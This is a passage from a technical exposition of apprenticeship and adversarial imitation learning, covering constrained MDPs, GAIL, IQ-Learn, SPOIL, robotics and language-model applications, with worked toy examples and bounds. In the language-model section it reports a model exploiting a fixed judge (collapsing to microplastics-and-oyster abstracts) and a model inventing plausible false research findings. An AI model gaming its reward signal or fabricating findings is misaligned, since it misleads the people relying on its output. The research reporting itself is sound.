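The average frequencies therefore approach 5/6 for the ring road and 1/6 for the back road, which is the solution of the linear program. The averaged policy has a gap of −0.144 after 100 rounds and −0.164 after 1,000 rounds, compared with an optimum of −0.167. The regret bound allows an excess over the optimum of 0.019 after 1,000 rounds, but the actual excess is 0.002.

No single round produces the right policy, which has to randomise, and later rounds get no closer to it, even though the weights stay close to the optimal 1/3 and 2/3. If the program stopped after round 1,001 and kept the latest policy, the courier would always take the ring road, with a gap of −0.1. If it stopped one round later, the courier would always take the back road, with a gap of 0.5.

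Making the policy player learn gradually does not stop this. When the weight on time is slightly too high, the policy shifts towards the faster route, and it keeps shifting until that weight has fallen below its optimal value. Each player reacts to an imbalance that the other is already correcting, so both overshoot. Averaging over iterations largely cancels these swings. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* shows this oscillation in a standard method with gradual updates, on a constrained problem with one state and two actions.

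### When both players learn gradually

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and multiplicative weights both solve a complete Markov decision process in each round. Online Apprenticeship Learning, the method by Shani and colleagues, instead makes a small improvement to the current policy. The policy player and the cost player both use mirror descent rather than responding optimally. Each mirror descent step reduces the current loss, with a penalty for moving far from the previous choice.

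For the policy player, the update in each state is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta\,Q_t(s,a)},$$

where $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. This is the multiplicative-weights rule again, applied to the actions in each state. The program only has to evaluate the current policy, not find the best one. The cost player raises the cost of every state-action pair that the learner visits more often than the expert, lowers the cost of pairs it visits less often, and clips each cost to stay between 0 and 1.

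The method also works when the transition probabilities are unknown. The learner acts in the environment, estimates the probabilities from the transitions it observes, and subtracts a bonus from the cost of state-action pairs it has rarely tried. The bonus encourages the learner to explore these pairs by lowering their apparent cost, possibly below the true cost.

Shani and colleagues measure performance during learning because a car learning on real roads incurs costs before its training ends. Their "apprenticeship regret" is the learner's excess cost over the expert, summed over all episodes, under the cost function in the class that makes this sum largest. Dividing the regret by the number of episodes gives the worst-case gap between the expert and a mixed policy that follows the policy from one episode chosen uniformly at random, so a bound on the regret also bounds this gap.

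For episodes of $H$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions, $K$ episodes of interaction and $N$ recorded expert episodes, their theorem bounds the gap per step by a constant times

$$HS\sqrt{\frac{A}{K}}+\sqrt{\frac{HSA}{N}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from the two players' regrets and shrinks as the learner practises. The second comes from estimating the expert's behaviour, and no amount of practice reduces it. Since the class contains every cost between 0 and 1, including the cost that is zero everywhere, $\alpha^*$ is zero and the theorem gives no improvement over the expert.

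$T$ in the earlier bounds counts rounds in which Syed and Schapire's algorithm solves a complete decision process with known transitions, whereas $K$ counts rounds that each use one episode of experience and one update requiring little computation.

Shani and colleagues tested the effect of exploration on a chain with two states and 32 steps. One action usually keeps the agent in the first state, and the other sends it irreversibly to the second. The expert always tries to stay. Over 10,000 episodes, regret was consistently lower with the exploration bonus than without it, whatever the number of recordings. Exploration can help even though the apprentice only has to follow the expert, because when the chain is very random, few recordings remain in the first state for long, so they provide little information about that state at later steps. When the chain was nearly deterministic, using the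 recordings to initialise the transition estimates helped almost as much as exploring.

In another test, each episode began in one of 50 states. Behaviour cloning acted at random in starting states that were missing from the recordings. Online Apprenticeship Learning, initialised with the cloned policy, had much lower regret when recordings were scarce, because the cost player penalised it for failing to end up where the expert did. The two methods had almost the same regret once the recordings covered most of the starting states. A version with neural-network policies also imitated experts on simulated robots, using ten recordings of each expert.

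### Convergence of the last policy

A mixed policy has practical drawbacks. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* points out that the program has to store every policy computed, and that the guarantee holds only on average over the random draw. A single drawn policy may break the limits badly, as it does when the courier draws the back road. Converting the mixture to a stationary policy avoids the random draw but requires the occupancy measure of each policy, which is hard to compute in large problems.

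Recent research on constrained Markov decision processes therefore seeks guarantees for the last policy, or "last iterate". *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the goal as convergence at a rate that does not depend on the number of states and actions, with any number of constraints. According to its survey, a standard primal-dual method with natural policy gradients has a guarantee only for the average over rounds, and later variants have guarantees for the last policy, but all of these results are limited to a single constraint.

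The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds terms to the Lagrangian, such as Ho and Ermon's entropy term, to remove the ties between policies. With such a term, whose coefficient is $\tau$, small changes in the weights change the best policy only slightly. The courier's best response is then to choose each route with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}/\tau}$, instead of jumping from one route to another.

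This lets the algorithm converge, but to the solution of a slightly different problem. With $\tau=0.05$ the courier's regularised solution has a gap of −0.166, almost the optimum of −0.167. With $\tau=0.2$ the gap is −0.111, and the courier takes the motorway on 17% of trips, although the optimal policy never uses it. A smaller $\tau$ gives a better solution but makes the best response change more sharply with the weights, so the algorithm must take smaller steps.

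*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* proves how much computation this takes for discounted problems with several constraints. To get within a multiple of $\varepsilon$ of the optimal cost and of every limit, the algorithm uses an entropy coefficient proportional to $\varepsilon$. The faster versions also add a penalty of the same order on the squared Lagrange multipliers. The table gives the number of policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the factor by which that number grows when $\varepsilon$ is halved.

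| Policy updates per multiplier update | Penalty on multipliers | Evaluations | Growth when $\varepsilon$ halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | No | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 |
| About $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Yes | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 |
| One | Yes | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 32 |
| One, after an accurate start | Yes | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 |
| Two, after an accurate start | Yes | $1/\varepsilon^{2.75}$ | 7 |

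In the first two rows, the program solves each regularised decision process almost exactly before it changes the multipliers, so it can reach the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate typical of guarantees for averages. If it makes only one policy update between changes, the policy lags behind the multipliers, and they have to change slowly enough for it to keep up. An accurate start means solving the first regularised problem to high precision, which keeps the lag small from the beginning. These rates assume that the program evaluates each policy exactly.

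Most earlier guarantees for the last policy also assumed coverage, meaning that the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability. The toy car violates this assumption because every trip starts on the road. According to the paper's comparison, a 2024 method that avoided the assumption needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ evaluations and worked only for tasks of fixed length. Two results from 2026 are closer to the new rates but more restrictive. One reaches $1/\varepsilon^6$ for several constraints but still assumes coverage. The other reaches $1/\varepsilon^4$ without assuming coverage, but it handles only a single constraint and makes strong assumptions about the form of the policy.

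The new theorems still require the Slater condition from Ding and colleagues' work, that some policy stays strictly within every limit. An apprentice's limits are the expert's own costs, so the condition holds only if $\alpha^*$ is negative. It therefore fails for every symmetric class and whenever the expert is optimal for some cost in the class. The theorems as stated do not cover the apprentice's problem in those cases, but the same techniques may still work because the weights of the convex class are bounded without the condition.

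## Neural-network policies and learned cost functions

Most of the algorithms so far store a number for every state or solve a complete decision process in each round. Neither is practical when the state consists of several hundred sensor readings. The usual substitute is a neural-network policy, a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that takes the state and returns the probability of each action. Ho and colleagues trained such policies by gradient descent on the worst-case gap itself.

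### The gradient of the gap

Let $c^*$ be the cost in the class that is worst for the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The gradient of the gap is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\delta_C(\pi_\theta,\pi_E)=\nabla_\theta\,\rho_{c^*}(\pi_\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q_{c^*}(s,a).$$

The expert's cost does not depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. Changing $\theta$ also changes which cost is worst, but this has no first-order effect because $c^*$ already maximises the difference. If several costs tie for worst, the gap has no single gradient. The last expression is the standard policy gradient for a known cost. As in Shani and colleagues' update, $Q_{c^*}(s,a)$ is the expected total cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, so a descent step makes costly actions less likely.

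In each round, the basic algorithm, IM-REINFORCE, runs the current policy to collect trajectories. It uses them and the expert's recordings to find the worst cost, estimates the gradient and adjusts $\theta$ slightly. It needs no table of transition probabilities. For the Euclidean class, the worst weights are

$$\hat w=\frac{\hat x_\pi-\hat x_E}{\|\hat x_\pi-\hat x_E\|_2},$$

where $\hat x_\pi$ and $\hat x_E$ are the learner's and the expert's estimated vectors of expected basis costs. Apart from the scaling, Abbeel and Ng's projection method uses the same weights, but computes them for a mixture of policies instead of the current one.

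Suppose the courier takes each of the three routes a third of the time. Its expected time is 0.4 and its expected risk is 0.467, while the expert's are both 0.5, so the gap is 0.105. The worst weights are −0.95 on time and −0.32 on risk. They give the back road a cost of −0.95 and the other two routes a cost of −0.32 each. A gradient step of size 1 on the log probabilities raises the back road's probability to 0.38 and lowers the gap to 0.088. The courier was already faster and safer than the expert, but the step makes it slower because, with the Euclidean class, any difference from the expert adds to the gap, even an improvement.

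### Why the steps need a limit

Estimates of this gradient are very noisy. Ho and colleagues warn that IM-REINFORCE converges slowly and can diverge even with reasonable step sizes. The gradient also describes only how the cost changes near the current policy $\pi_0$. The resulting prediction $L_c(\pi)$ of a new policy's cost assumes that the new policy visits each state as often as $\pi_0$ does, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the step gets larger.

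Trust region policy optimisation, an earlier method for known costs, limits the resulting error. Ho and colleagues extended its bound to the whole cost class. For costs between −1 and 1, the normalised version is

$$\delta_C(\pi,\pi_E)\le\max_{c\in C}\big(L_c(\pi)-\rho_c(\pi_E)\big)+\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty does not depend on the cost, so it stays outside the maximum. The two sides are equal at $\pi=\pi_0$, so any policy that lowers the right side also lowers the gap.

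The penalty used in the proof is too large to use directly. With $\gamma=0.99$ its coefficient is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.0001 in a single state adds almost 4 to the bound, although no gap can exceed 2. Finding the maximum divergence over all states is also impractical. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty and required the average divergence over visited states to stay below a fixed limit. This version, IM-TRPO, is no longer proven to improve the policy at every step.

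As it searches for the next policy within the limit, IM-TRPO recomputes the worst weights for each candidate by adding the predicted change in expected basis costs to $\hat x_\pi-\hat x_E$ and rescaling the result. The step therefore accounts for the opponent's response without new simulation. In one test environment, a round took 8 to 9 seconds, the same as ordinary trust region optimisation with a known cost.

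### The 2016 experiments

Ho and colleagues first checked how much performance they lost by giving up the linear program. On 64 × 64 grids with randomly generated costs and optimal experts, IM-REINFORCE achieved at least 98% of the performance of Syed and colleagues' linear program. On a grid with 65,536 states, IM-REINFORCE took about 4 minutes, while the linear program took 10 on average. However, these policies were tables instead of neural networks, and the gradients were exact, which requires known transition probabilities.

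In a second test, an agent moved in a plane, catching some coloured targets and avoiding others. With 27, 52 or 102 sensor features, IM-TRPO imitated the expert almost perfectly, while IM-REINFORCE learned much more slowly.

The hardest test was a highway simulator with three human driving styles. The policy received readings from 30 rangefinders for the road edges and 60 for other cars, along with the car's speed and turning rate. Its input covered five time steps, for a total of 610 numbers. The comparison method was Levine and Koltun's 2012 inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which had the full state of the road and a model of the environment. The table shows average speeds in km/h.

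| Style | Human | Levine and Koltun's method | IM-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.2 | 158.1 | 147.8 |
| Evasive | 149.5 | 150.1 | 110.4 |
| Tailgating | 115.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 |

Ho and colleagues concluded that the learned behaviour resembled the demonstrations qualitatively and quantitatively. That is generous for the evasive style, where the learner was 26% slower than the human. It was 7% slower in the aggressive style. When tailgating, it was 15% slower and spent 71 seconds behind other cars, compared with the human's 99.5. Still, the three learned styles were clearly different from one another, and the learner could use only what its own sensors detected.

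### A classifier as the cost function

These experiments used hand-written basis costs. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced later the same year, learns the cost function too. Instead of restricting costs to a small class, GAIL allows any negative cost and charges the opponent a penalty $\psi(c)$ for its choice:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_c\ \big(\langle\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_E},c\rangle-\psi(c)\big).$$

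The worst-case gap is a special case, in which $\psi$ is zero for costs in the class and infinite for all others. Junca and Leiva's charge for departing from a prior guess is another. GAIL's penalty is an average over the expert's behaviour,

$$\psi(c)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big[-c(s,a)-\log\big(1-e^{c(s,a)}\big)\big].$$

The penalty is large if the opponent assigns costs close to zero, the maximum, to things the expert does. Its form looks odd, but writing the cost as $c=\log D$, with $D$ between 0 and 1, makes most of the terms cancel. The opponent's problem becomes

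$$\max_D\ \sum_{s,a}\Big(\mu_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\mu_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

This is the standard objective for training a classifier, where $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert. GAIL trains a neural network, called the discriminator, as the classifier. Each round consists of one gradient step on the discriminator and one trust region step on the policy, with $\log D$ as the policy's cost. This method comes from generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce images that a classifier mislabels as real.

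The best possible classifier is $D=\mu_\pi/(\mu_\pi+\mu_{\pi_E})$. When the courier takes each route a third of the time, $D$ is 0.4 for the motorway and the back road and close to 1 for the ring road, which the expert never uses. The motorway and the back road then each have a cost of −0.92, while the ring road has a cost of almost 0, so the learner stops taking the ring road. Once the learner matches the expert, both remaining routes have a cost of −0.69, so neither is preferable.

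With the best classifier, the objective equals $D_{\mathrm{JS}}-\log4$, where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is the sum of each measure's Kullback–Leibler divergence from their average, and it is zero only if the measures are identical. It also limits the learner's excess cost. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the occupancy measures sum to at most $2\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}$. That sum is the worst-case gap over all costs between −1 and 1, so a divergence of 0.0001 means that the learner's excess is at most 0.02 under any such cost. But a trained discriminator may miss differences that the best classifier would find, so the divergence may not be small even when the discriminator can't tell the learner from the expert.

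Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts that had been trained by reinforcement learning on the true cost. Each recorded trajectory had about 50 state-action pairs. GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a three-dimensional humanoid it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried. Behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance on the humanoid, although it needed fewer recordings than GAIL on an arm-reaching task. IM-TRPO with linear cost classes did well on simple tasks but performed worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning with the true cost.

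### What a local solution means

The worst-case gap and GAIL's objective are convex in the occupancy measure but not in a network's parameters. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a policy that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists.

In the toy car example, suppose the class contains a single cost, which charges 0.2 for a slow step and 1 for an off-road step. The expert always goes fast and steers back, at an expected cost of 0.083. Suppose the learner always goes slowly, at a cost of 0.2, but would stay on the grass if it ever left the road. Going fast occasionally would raise its cost, because the car would get stuck on the grass. Learning to steer back would not change its cost, because the car never leaves the road. Going fast lowers the cost only once the learner would steer back at least 29% of the time.

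There is no such local minimum in the space of occupancy measures, because mixing in a little of the expert's occupancy measure immediately lowers the cost. But the policy corresponding to this mixture always steers the car back when it is off the road, so a small change in the occupancy measure requires a large change in the policy.

A local solution can still have a guarantee relative to the expert. With a linear cost class, one can run the learned policy, estimate its expected basis costs and compute the gap between its cost and the expert's under the worst cost in the class. Apart from estimation error, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most this gap for any true cost in the class, however the policy was found. It is still unknown how much better another policy could do. With a neural cost function, finding the worst cost is another non-convex problem, so this check is not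 available in general.

Some network-based methods have global guarantees. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, proved that GAIL with neural networks can reach a global optimum and derived a rate of convergence, the first such result to their knowledge. Such a theorem applies to a specified algorithm under its assumptions, not to every program that trains a policy against a discriminator.

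### One action-value function instead of a game

Adversarial training is often unstable because the policy and the cost function keep changing in response to each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced both with a single function $Q(s,a)$. If the objective rewards the policy's entropy, any such function determines a policy and a cost. In terms of costs, the relations are

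$$V(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{V(s)-Q(s,a)},$$

$$c_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

$V$ is a smoothed minimum of $Q$ over actions, and $\pi_Q$ is the best policy for the cost $c_Q$ with an entropy weight of 1. The program can therefore search over $Q$ alone, without solving an inner problem for the policy.

The lowest value that any policy can achieve under $c_Q$, counting the entropy reward, is $(1-\gamma)\langle\nu_0,V\rangle$. The expert's flow constraints turn this into an average of $V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ over the expert's state-action pairs. After subtracting the expert's cost, the terms in the next state cancel, leaving $V(s)-Q(s,a)$, which is $\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$. The whole objective is therefore

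$$\max_Q\ \sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)-\psi(c_Q).$$

Without the penalty, this is behaviour cloning. The penalty, usually proportional to the average of $c_Q^2$ over the expert's behaviour, connects each state to the ones that follow it. In this form the method needs only recordings of the expert. Another version also evaluates $V$ at states the learner visits while interacting with the environment.

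Garg and colleagues proved that when $Q$ can be any function, the objective is concave in $Q$ and has a unique solution, which is the saddle point of the original game. Using a neural network for $Q$ again loses this concavity, because $Q$ is not linear in the network's parameters. If the program has only recordings, the objective, like behaviour cloning, does not determine what the learner does in states the expert never visits.

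With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, compared with the expert's 5,313 and GAIL's 233. On the other four robots, IQ-Learn reached between 93% and 100% of the expert's score. GAIL succeeded on a humanoid in Ho and Ermon's own experiments, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the set-up. The cost that IQ-Learn recovers depends on how the environment behaves, so a designer cannot simply reuse that cost in a different environment.

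Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, derived a related method with a guarantee against the expert. It starts from an identity known as the performance-difference lemma. For the true cost,

$$\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)-\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi_E)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big[V^\pi(s)-Q^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q^\pi$ and $V^\pi$ are the learner's expected total costs with and without a prescribed first action. In every state the expert visits, the identity compares the learner's usual choice with the expert's action, assuming that the learner takes over afterwards. The learner doesn't know $Q^\pi$, so an opponent picks the worst function from a class of candidates. The policy responds with a multiplicative-weights update in each state, and the algorithm returns the policy from a random round.

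This method, SPOIL, needs only recordings, and its guarantee holds for any expert, including one who behaves erratically or takes the whole history into account. It replaces the assumption about the true cost with a stronger assumption about values, that the class contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$. Halving the permitted excess requires about four times as many recordings if these functions are weighted sums of known features, and sixteen times as many for general classes. Moulin and colleagues also trained a neural version, which did better than behaviour cloning on standard benchmarks. But the proof requires the opponent to find the worst function in the class, which gradient training of a network does not ensure.

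### Legged robots

Robotics researchers now mostly use a variant of GAIL called adversarial motion priors. Its discriminator receives short transitions between body positions, usually from recordings of people or animals, without the actions that produced them. The training reward adds the discriminator's score for natural movement to a reward for the task. *DAMP* (2026) trains a humanoid to walk this way and adds a penalty on the discriminator's gradient to stabilise training. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses 90 clips of people dodging and trains a separate discriminator for each of four directions.

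Such a robot isn't guaranteed to do as well as the person in the recordings. With a task reward, the designer must again choose weights, and the robot may get a worse style score in exchange for a better task score. The designer often wants this tradeoff, since a recording of someone walking doesn't specify where the robot should go.

The recordings can also be impossible to copy. *PDM* (2026) explains that fitting human motion to a robot's body can produce feet that slide or sink into the ground, and movements beyond the motors' limits. The best achievable gap $\alpha^*$ can then be positive. Stabilising the discriminator does not help, because the impossible motions remain the target. *PDM* instead combines adversarial imitation with a method that tracks recorded motions frame by frame.

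Another drawback, according to *FMP* (2026), is that every new policy needs a new discriminator and access to all the recordings. Several recent methods, including *FMP*, train a generative model of the motions once and derive a fixed reward from it. Designers can reuse this reward for other tasks, but unlike a discriminator, it doesn't adapt to the learner's weaknesses.

### Language models

Text generation is also a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and together they determine the next state. Supervised fine-tuning on example texts is behaviour cloning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters using the IQ-Learn objective above in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A single coefficient in the objective controls how far training departs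 from ordinary fine-tuning. They reported small gains in task performance and more varied output. They also tested GAIL, but to keep it stable they had to start from a fine-tuned model and add loss terms, including the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

More recent work uses adversarial imitation to teach reasoning. The examples contain questions and expert answers but not the reasoning behind them, so the discriminator evaluates only the answers, and the model has to find reasoning that leads to answers that pass for an expert's. In Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov's *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), one language model both generates answers and acts as the critic, which compares an expert's answer with a generated one and either identifies the expert's or declares a tie. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, train a separate judge and use its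 estimated probability that an answer is an expert's as the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these methods, for supervised fine-tuning, and for reinforcement learning from a program that checks answers.

| Task | Study | Supervised | Adversarial | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching 24 with four numbers | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
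| Four-digit multiplication | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Chemical formulas | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

The adversarial methods score close to or above the answer checker without using information about which generated answers are correct. Their leads in multiplication and code are within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained their method for longer than the baselines. Supervised fine-tuning scored very low in multiplication because the examples contained no reasoning, so the model learned to state the product directly. On chemical formulas, where reasoning seems to matter less, supervised fine-tuning was best.

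Both methods had to deal with the instability of a two-player game. Cai and colleagues keep training the critic on all earlier answers, much as Abbeel and Ng chose each cost against all earlier policies. Without the earlier answers, a smaller model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with supervised fine-tuning. Bou and colleagues skip updates to the judge when it becomes too accurate, because a judge that is always right gives the model little to learn from.

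One of their experiments shows why the judge has to keep learning. They had a model write research abstracts, with access to real biomedical abstracts only through the judge. When the judge learned alongside it, the model came to write varied biomedical abstracts. When the judge was a fixed, existing language model that had been given the expected field, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The model had exploited a weakness in the fixed cost function, and nothing in the training corrected it.

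Neither study gives a bound on how much worse than the expert the model can be. Their evidence is the test results, which are hardest to interpret when no program can check the answers. In the last experiment by Bou and colleagues, a model wrote abstracts for grant proposals from their titles alone. Scientists who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with at most 37% when one of three leading commercial models wrote the generated abstract. Five language models made this mistake only 35% of the time, so the scientists had missed some differences. The better generated abstracts cited preliminary findings, which the model must have invented because it had no research results to draw on. The judge saw only the title and the abstract, so it could not penalise a plausible false finding.

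## Large state spaces and the error from approximate constraints

The linear program has one variable for every state-action pair and one flow equation for every state. A car whose state consists of ten sensor readings, each with ten possible values, has ten billion states, so a solver could not even store the program. Neural-network policies avoid this problem but give up convexity. Kamoutsi and colleagues kept the problem convex and instead described the occupancy measure with a few parameters:

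$$\mu_\theta(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^m\theta_j\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

The features $\phi_j$ are fixed functions of the state and action, so a program can compute any entry of $\mu_\theta$ as needed. But on a grid of 65,536 cells, the flow constraints are 65,536 equations, and 100 features give only 100 unknowns, so the equations usually have no exact solution. When they have none, $\mu_\theta$ is not the occupancy measure of any policy. The usual formula still turns it into a policy $\pi_\theta$, but that policy's real costs differ from those the program calculated.

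Suppose the approximation for the toy car assigns a share of 0.89 to going slowly, 0.10 to going fast and 0.01 to driving on the grass. The resulting policy goes fast on about 10% of road steps and never steers back. Its real off-road share is 0.083, about eight times the approximate value.

### How far the policy can be from the approximation

The flow violation in state $s$ is the difference between the two sides of its flow equation:

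$$f_\theta(s)=\sum_a\mu_\theta(s,a)-(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)-\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu_\theta(s',a').$$

Let $F(\theta)$ be the sum of its absolute values over all states. The approximation may also contain negative shares, which make no sense as frequencies. Let $N(\theta)$ be the sum of their absolute values. To extract a policy, the program treats negative shares as zero, and in a state with no positive share it chooses all actions with equal probability. Kamoutsi and colleagues proved that

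$$\sum_{s,a}\big|\mu_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)-\mu_\theta(s,a)\big|\le\frac{2N(\theta)+F(\theta)}{1-\gamma}.$$

They prove this by summing a series over time steps, but the argument that showed the flow equations to have a unique solution also works here. Suppose first that no share is negative. The definitions of $\pi_\theta$ and $f_\theta$ give

$$\mu_\theta(s,a)=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\mu_\theta(s',a')+f_\theta(s)\Big].$$

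The real occupancy measure satisfies the same equation without $f_\theta$. Subtracting the two equations, taking absolute values and summing gives $D\le\gamma D+F(\theta)$, where $D$ is the distance between the two vectors, so $D\le F(\theta)/(1-\gamma)$. Setting negative shares to zero changes the vector by $N(\theta)$ and the flow violation by at most $(1+\gamma)N(\theta)$. Together these changes add $2N(\theta)/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound.

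In the toy example, the violation is 0.008 in each of the two states, so $F$ is 0.016 and the lemma bounds the distance by 0.16. The actual distance is 0.147. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a violation amounts to cars vanishing from one state and reappearing in another, and each of those cars also affects later steps. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the same violation could cause an error ten times as large.

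### A penalty in place of the constraints

Since the constraints usually can't hold exactly, the method adds their violation to the objective. Kamoutsi and colleagues use the box class, for which the gap is a sum of absolute differences, and minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^k\big|\langle\mu_\theta,c_i\rangle-\hat\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E)\big|+\lambda\big(N(\theta)+F(\theta)\big),$$

where $\hat\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E)$ is the expert's expected cost as estimated from the recordings, and $\lambda$ is the price of a violation. This loss is convex in $\theta$, and the only remaining restriction is that the length of $\theta$ must not exceed a radius $R$.

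The program minimises the loss by stochastic subgradient descent. A subgradient takes the place of the gradient where a function has a kink, as the absolute value does at zero. Computing the exact subgradient would require a sum over every state and every state-action pair. In each round, the program instead samples one state and one pair and divides each one's contribution by its probability of being sampled, which makes the estimate correct on average. After $T$ rounds, it averages the parameters and extracts a policy.

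The number of rounds depends on the number of features and not directly on the number of states. It also depends on how well the sampling probabilities match the features, because a state-action pair with large feature values and a tiny sampling probability makes the estimates very noisy. A simulator that only produces next states is not enough to run the method, because the subgradient uses the sign of the violation in the sampled state, and computing that sign requires the transition probabilities from every state-action pair that can lead to that state.

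### The terms of the bound

Let $b$ be the largest sum of absolute basis costs at any state-action pair. The theorem sets $\lambda=1/\varepsilon$ and assumes positive features, scaled here so that each sums to at most one. With enough rounds and recordings, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, with high probability and for every permitted $\theta$,

$$\begin{aligned}\delta_C(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\le{}&\delta_C(\pi_\theta,\pi_E)+\Big(\frac{4b}{1-\gamma}+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)\big(N(\theta)+F(\theta)\big)\\&+\frac{2b}{1-\gamma}\big(bR\sqrt m+k\big)\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)\varepsilon.\end{aligned}$$

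The bound compares the learner with any policy that the features can describe, and $\delta_C(\pi_\theta,\pi_E)$ is the gap between that policy and the expert. The term with $N(\theta)+F(\theta)$ is the error from describing the comparison policy imperfectly. It is zero if some combination of features is exactly the occupancy measure of a good policy.

The term with $bR\sqrt m+k$ arises because the penalty is finite, so the optimiser may violate the constraints somewhat to match the expert better. A large penalty keeps this violation to the order of $\varepsilon$, and the lemma converts it into an error in cost. The final $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ accounts for the finite number of rounds and demonstrations.

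Lowering $\varepsilon$ shrinks the term for the optimiser's own violation but increases the weight on the comparison policy's violation. With 64 basis costs that don't overlap (so $b=1$), 100 features, $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the first term is $1480\,\varepsilon$, and keeping it below 0.1 requires an $\varepsilon$ of at most about 0.00007. At that value, the comparison policy's violation is multiplied by nearly 15,000, so it must be below about 0.000007 to add less than 0.1. If each feature sums to one, the theorem also prescribes more than $10^{21}$ rounds.

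A fixed price gives a much better guarantee. By the lemma, the extracted policy's real mismatch with the expert exceeds the calculated one by at most $b(2N+F)/(1-\gamma)$. If $\lambda=2b/(1-\gamma)$, the penalty already covers this excess, so the loss is an upper bound on the real mismatch. Minimising the loss then yields

$$\delta_C(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\le\delta_C(\pi_\theta,\pi_E)+\frac{4b}{1-\gamma}\big(N(\theta)+F(\theta)\big)$$

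plus the errors from optimisation and estimation. In the same example, a comparison policy with a violation of 0.0025 adds only 0.1. The minimum number of rounds, calculated in the same way, falls to about four million. Kamoutsi and colleagues did not test the penalty method in experiments, so it is unclear how it performs with either price.

### A saddle point with few parameters

In 2021, Kamoutsi and colleagues approximated the saddle-point problem instead. The features $\phi_j$ are now probability distributions over state-action pairs, and the parameters $\theta_j$ are non-negative and sum to one, so negative shares cannot occur. The multipliers of the flow constraints get a compact form too, $u_\omega(s)=\sum_{j=1}^n\omega_j\psi_j(s)$, with a limit on $\omega$ that keeps $u_\omega$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ for some $\beta\ge2$. The cost class is the convex one. The Lagrangian from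 the exact problem becomes

$$L(\theta,\omega,w)=\langle\mu_\theta,c_w\rangle-\rho_{c_w}(\pi_E)-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_su_\omega(s)f_\theta(s).$$

The last term charges for flow violations, but at a price that varies between states and that the opponent chooses.

An algorithm that stops early finds only an approximate saddle point. The saddle-point residual measures its quality:

$$\epsilon_{\text{sad}}(\theta,\omega,w)=\max_{\omega',w'}L(\theta,\omega',w')-\min_{\theta'}L(\theta',\omega,w).$$

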